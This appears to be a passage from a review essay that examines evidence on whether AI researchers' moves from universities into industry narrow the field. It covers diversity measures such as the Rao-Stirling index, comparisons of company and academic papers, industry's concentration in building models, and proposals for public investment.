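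Moving to a company changes what AI researchers study only if they would have worked on something else at a university. Someone who was training large neural networks at Stanford may continue the same work at Google. Jurowetzki and colleagues therefore propose that later research compare the topics of researchers' papers before and after a move with those of peers who stayed.

Suppose 20% of Marta's papers were about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products, before she moved to a company, and 60% were afterward. Over the same years, the share rose from 20% to 35% for Elena, the university researcher she is matched with. Marta's share rose by 40 points and Elena's by 15, so the estimated effect of moving would be 25 points. That estimate would be too low if Elena took up the subject because companies had made it fashionable. The test would also leave out any work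 that Marta's employer kept secret.

### How to measure the diversity of a field

Jurowetzki and colleagues rely for evidence of narrowing on a study of the whole field that two of them helped to write. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022), a revision of a 2020 preprint, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos started with 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before journal review. They picked out the AI papers by subject label and vocabulary.

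They then used a topic model, software that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same abstracts. One group included "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare". The model treats each group as a topic and describes each paper as a mixture of topics. It found 750 topics, of which they discarded 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret.

Thematic diversity is how evenly research is spread over topics and how unlike one another those topics are. Klinger and colleagues used three kinds of measure. Balance covers only how evenly papers are spread. The Weitzman measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each one has. The Rao-Stirling index combines evenness and distance:

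D = sum, over every pair of topics i and j, of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two topics' shares of all research, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Topics that often appear in the same papers are close together, and topics that rarely do are far apart. With only two topics there is one pair, so the sum is easy to work out:

| Shares of the two topics | Distance | Rao-Stirling index |
|---|---|---|
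| 50% and 50% | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.200 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.050 |

If one topic grows from half of the research to 90%, the index falls by 64%, even though people still study both. Balance would also fall, but the Weitzman measure would stay the same as long as people still studied the smaller topic. The top and bottom rows would have the same balance score, because balance ignores how similar the topics are.

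### A plateau after 2017

By the balance and Rao-Stirling measures, AI research became much more diverse after 2012, but its diversity stopped increasing from about 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and mostly levelled off. Klinger and colleagues got broadly similar results when they used a different topic model, a wider definition of AI, or equal numbers of papers from each year. In some of these versions, diversity fell slightly towards the end of the period.

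This is better evidence that the diversity of AI research stopped growing than that it shrank. The timing also weakens the argument that companies narrow the field, because diversity rose for about half of the decade in which their share of AI research almost doubled. If companies were narrowing the field in those years, something else more than offset their effect, most likely the spread of deep learning into new subjects.

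The measures also use shares, which can hide growth. If a topic's share falls from 2% to 1% while the field grows from 1,000 papers to 10,000, the number of papers on the topic rises from 20 to 100. The index may fall even though the topic has five times as many papers. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that relative measures may understate the range of ideas in a growing field.

### Companies compared with universities

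Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without one, all from after 2015. They kept the samples equal in size because a larger collection tends to cover more topics. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. They were more often about advertising, recommendation systems and the hardware behind deep learning, while the other papers were more often about medical imaging, healthcare, and law and ethics.

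About 60% of the papers with a company author also had a university author, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate company research from academic research. The difference also became much less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations over 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how much each one published. This analysis covered 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each.

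They estimated the gap between companies and other organisations in 18 ways, and companies came out less diverse in 15 of them. But only five of the 18 estimates had a t-value beyond 2 in either direction. A t-value is an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty (its standard error), and chance can easily explain values below about 2. (The published table marks all 18 as statistically significant, including one with a t-value of 0.15, which must be a mistake.)

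Half of the estimates also use a separate baseline for each organisation, which makes them hard to interpret. Google, for example, was a company in all three years, so the data can't separate the effect of being a company from the effect of being Google. Among the nine estimates without these baselines, only two have t-values beyond 2.

Company papers could still be less diverse as a group, even if no single company is narrower than any university. This would happen, for example, if every company spread its work over the same 20 topics while each university covered a different 20.

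MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the organisations with the least diverse research, along with Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for individual organisations are very uncertain. The four universities collaborate heavily with companies. This may have influenced what they study, or they may be competing for recognition on the same popular problems.

Moves to industry were most visible at elite universities. A researcher who goes from Stanford to Google may leave one institution with a narrow range of research topics for another. In that case, the average difference in range between companies and universities is a poor guide to how that person's topics change.

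The gap could exist even if no researcher ever changed topic. If people who enjoy working on recommendation systems take company jobs, companies will publish a lot about recommendation systems. Klinger and colleagues list whether researchers change topics when they move as a question for future work.

Companies might also narrow the field without hiring anyone. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for the rest, and still had about twice as many after adjusting for topic, year and number of institutions. They speculate that other researchers follow the companies' lead. That is possible, but people also cite a paper because they used its software or compared their results with it, so citations alone can't show that anyone changed direction.

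### Industry and novelty in other sciences

Evidence from outside AI gives some reason to doubt that industry makes research less adventurous. *The field factor* (Shokhand, Kaushik and Mukherjee, 2026) studied 11.1 million journal papers in 1,639 scientific fields from 2000 to 2014. It counted a paper as novel if it cited two well-regarded journals that no paper had cited together in the previous 20 years, and if at least one later paper soon cited the same pair. Only 4% of papers met both conditions.

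Novel papers were more common in fields where industry published more. When industry's share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between fields, the odds that a paper was novel were 47% higher. For an average paper, that would mean a chance of a little under 6% instead of 4%. Novel papers in these fields also made a slightly wider range of new combinations, but the most distant pair of journals they combined was 2.6% closer together.

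The link was strongest among papers written entirely by university researchers, where the odds of novelty rose by 59%, compared with 2% for papers written entirely by company researchers. Companies may bring practical problems into a field that academics then solve in new ways, or they may choose to publish in fields where academics are already doing new things. Shokhand and colleagues make no claim about cause. They used industry's share from two years earlier, but this helps only a little to rule out the second explanation, since a field that is producing new work usually keeps doing so for longer than that.

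Novelty is also different from thematic diversity, since researchers could keep finding new combinations while all working on the same few topics. The study covers AI poorly because it leaves out conference papers and ends in 2014, before most of the company hiring that worried Jurowetzki and colleagues. It gives reason to doubt that industry research is generally unoriginal, but it can't settle what happened in AI.

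### How other authors use the findings

Later authors often cite the research on AI researchers' moves into industry to support broader arguments about company power. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cite the 2025 follow-up when they call the migration of AI researchers "well-documented". The follow-up supports that description. They also argue that the profit motive steers effort towards "commercially lucrative but socially narrow outcomes", but counts of moves can't establish this.

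They cite other evidence for that from Strauss and colleagues, who found that companies' AI safety work concentrates on training and testing models before release and gives less attention to problems after release, such as bias. This research looks directly at topics, but it again compares organisations, so it doesn't show that any researcher's interests changed after a move.

Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, cites Jurowetzki and colleagues to show that a growing number of people switch from universities to companies, and that industry can "even manage to attract senior academics". Jurowetzki and colleagues found that some senior academics did leave, but that junior ones were more likely to. Houssard also cites Klinger and colleagues as showing that AI research increasingly focuses on a limited number of tasks and methods. That claim is stronger than their finding, which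 was that the diversity of AI research had plateaued.

Houssard's own results suggest that companies influence academics by a different route, through joint projects. In a sample of about 9,000 AI papers with published code, purely academic teams still worked quite differently from teams with company members. Mixed teams chose questions and methods closer to those of industry, and their papers and code were more successful. If academics take on companies' priorities mainly through joint projects, keeping researchers at universities would not by itself protect their independence.

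The most prominent use is an essay by Sanders and Schneier, first published in Nature and reposted by Schneier in March 2026. They cite the follow-up study's 100-fold figure for young, highly cited researchers and argue that such losses threaten curiosity-driven research and independent criticism of the industry. The finding supports their claim about who leaves, but the damage to criticism is their own inference.

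They don't want universities to join a bidding war. They first propose that universities build AI as a public good, as several Swiss institutions did with Apertus, a language model with open code, training data and development process. They also want universities to raise pay for graduate students and postdocs while limiting it for star professors. Finally, they want universities to offer rewards that companies can't, by protecting intellectual freedom and by counting public service and open-source software towards promotion.

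Raising junior researchers' pay fits the evidence that young people are the most likely to leave. Limiting the pay of stars is riskier, because highly cited researchers are also unusually likely to leave. Sanders and Schneier could reply that universities can't match the top company salaries, and that the money would keep more people if universities spread it across more researchers.

### Industry's weight and the power of a few firms

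Debates about concentration often merge the claim that industry outweighs academia with the claim that a few firms dominate industry. If a thousand competing firms together employed 90% of AI researchers, industry would outweigh academia without any firm controlling much. Three firms could also own all the best models while universities wrote most of the papers.

The 2021 study counts researchers who moved from universities to companies, which is evidence about the balance between academia and industry. Showing that a few firms dominate would require data on how researchers, computing power or models are divided among companies. Many researchers moved to Google and Facebook, and Miserocchi and colleagues found a shift towards six big technology firms. Both findings are relevant, but neither measures how much of the industry's research those firms control.

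Industry's lead is clearest in building models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that industry made over 90% of notable models in 2025. In 2023, by contrast, industry made 51 notable models, academia made 15 and the two made 21 together, according to *The New Gravity* (Akbarialiabad, Grada and colleagues, 2026).

Cost explains much of this. Akbarialiabad and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power to train GPT-4 cost $78 million and that for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. These costs limit how many companies can compete. Stanford HAI also reports that a small number of organisations increasingly control the most advanced systems, which is more direct evidence of concentration in a few firms than any count of researchers who changed jobs.

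Akbarialiabad and colleagues report, however, that academia was still the leading source of highly cited AI research in 2025. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen.

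A smaller share of papers doesn't mean that companies are doing less research. The conferences published about ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so industry's share could fall while its number of papers grew. Researchers also publish less after joining companies, so industry can gain researchers while its share of papers falls. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish work close to their products.

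Since 2018, papers with industry authors have more often led academic papers in documenting things like code, data and hardware, though over the whole period the difference was small enough to be chance. Companies' models, however, have become less open. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code, according to Fudan University's summary of the Stanford report. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check the products that make a company powerful, even when they can check its conference papers.

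### What public money could do

Jurowetzki and colleagues call for public investment in AI research, and Klinger and colleagues give an economic reason for it. A company that keeps funding research on an unfashionable method pays for the work, but everyone benefits if the method later proves useful, so companies will tend to spend too little on alternatives. Deep learning was once such an alternative. Researchers had many of its main ideas by the 1980s, but those ideas became practical at scale only in the 2010s, with better hardware and more data.

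Public money could also pay for independent checks on companies' models. Eastwood's article *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* describes a 2023 Science paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Thompson points out that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model to compare it with, which takes resources. US agencies outside the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

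Thompson also says company research brings "cheaper and better products and services". Academics widely use PyTorch and TensorFlow, free tools for building neural networks from Meta and Google. Chesterman and Loy give the example of predicting protein structures, a problem biochemists had struggled with for half a century. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on it. Universities might eventually have made the same advance, but it is hard to argue that science would have been better off if DeepMind had not hired researchers.

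A large role for industry doesn't have to crowd out universities. Thompson compares AI with drug research, where universities can afford to look for new drug targets and companies pay for clinical trials. He thinks AI work is harder to divide between them, because a new version of ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model, which its owner controls.

More diversity in research is also not always better. Klinger and colleagues concede that some academics may keep using older methods out of habit, or because they lack the skills or equipment for newer ones. If so, the field could narrow partly because researchers adopt methods that work.

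Public investment in computing power could slow the brain drain without making research more diverse. Governments have begun to provide researchers with shared computing power, through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in the United States and Isambard-AI in Britain. This may persuade some people to stay at universities and let them study large models independently, but many of them would use it for deep learning. To sustain neglected methods, governments would have to fund them directly, and Klinger and colleagues warn that officials would know less than the researchers applying for money about which methods were promising.
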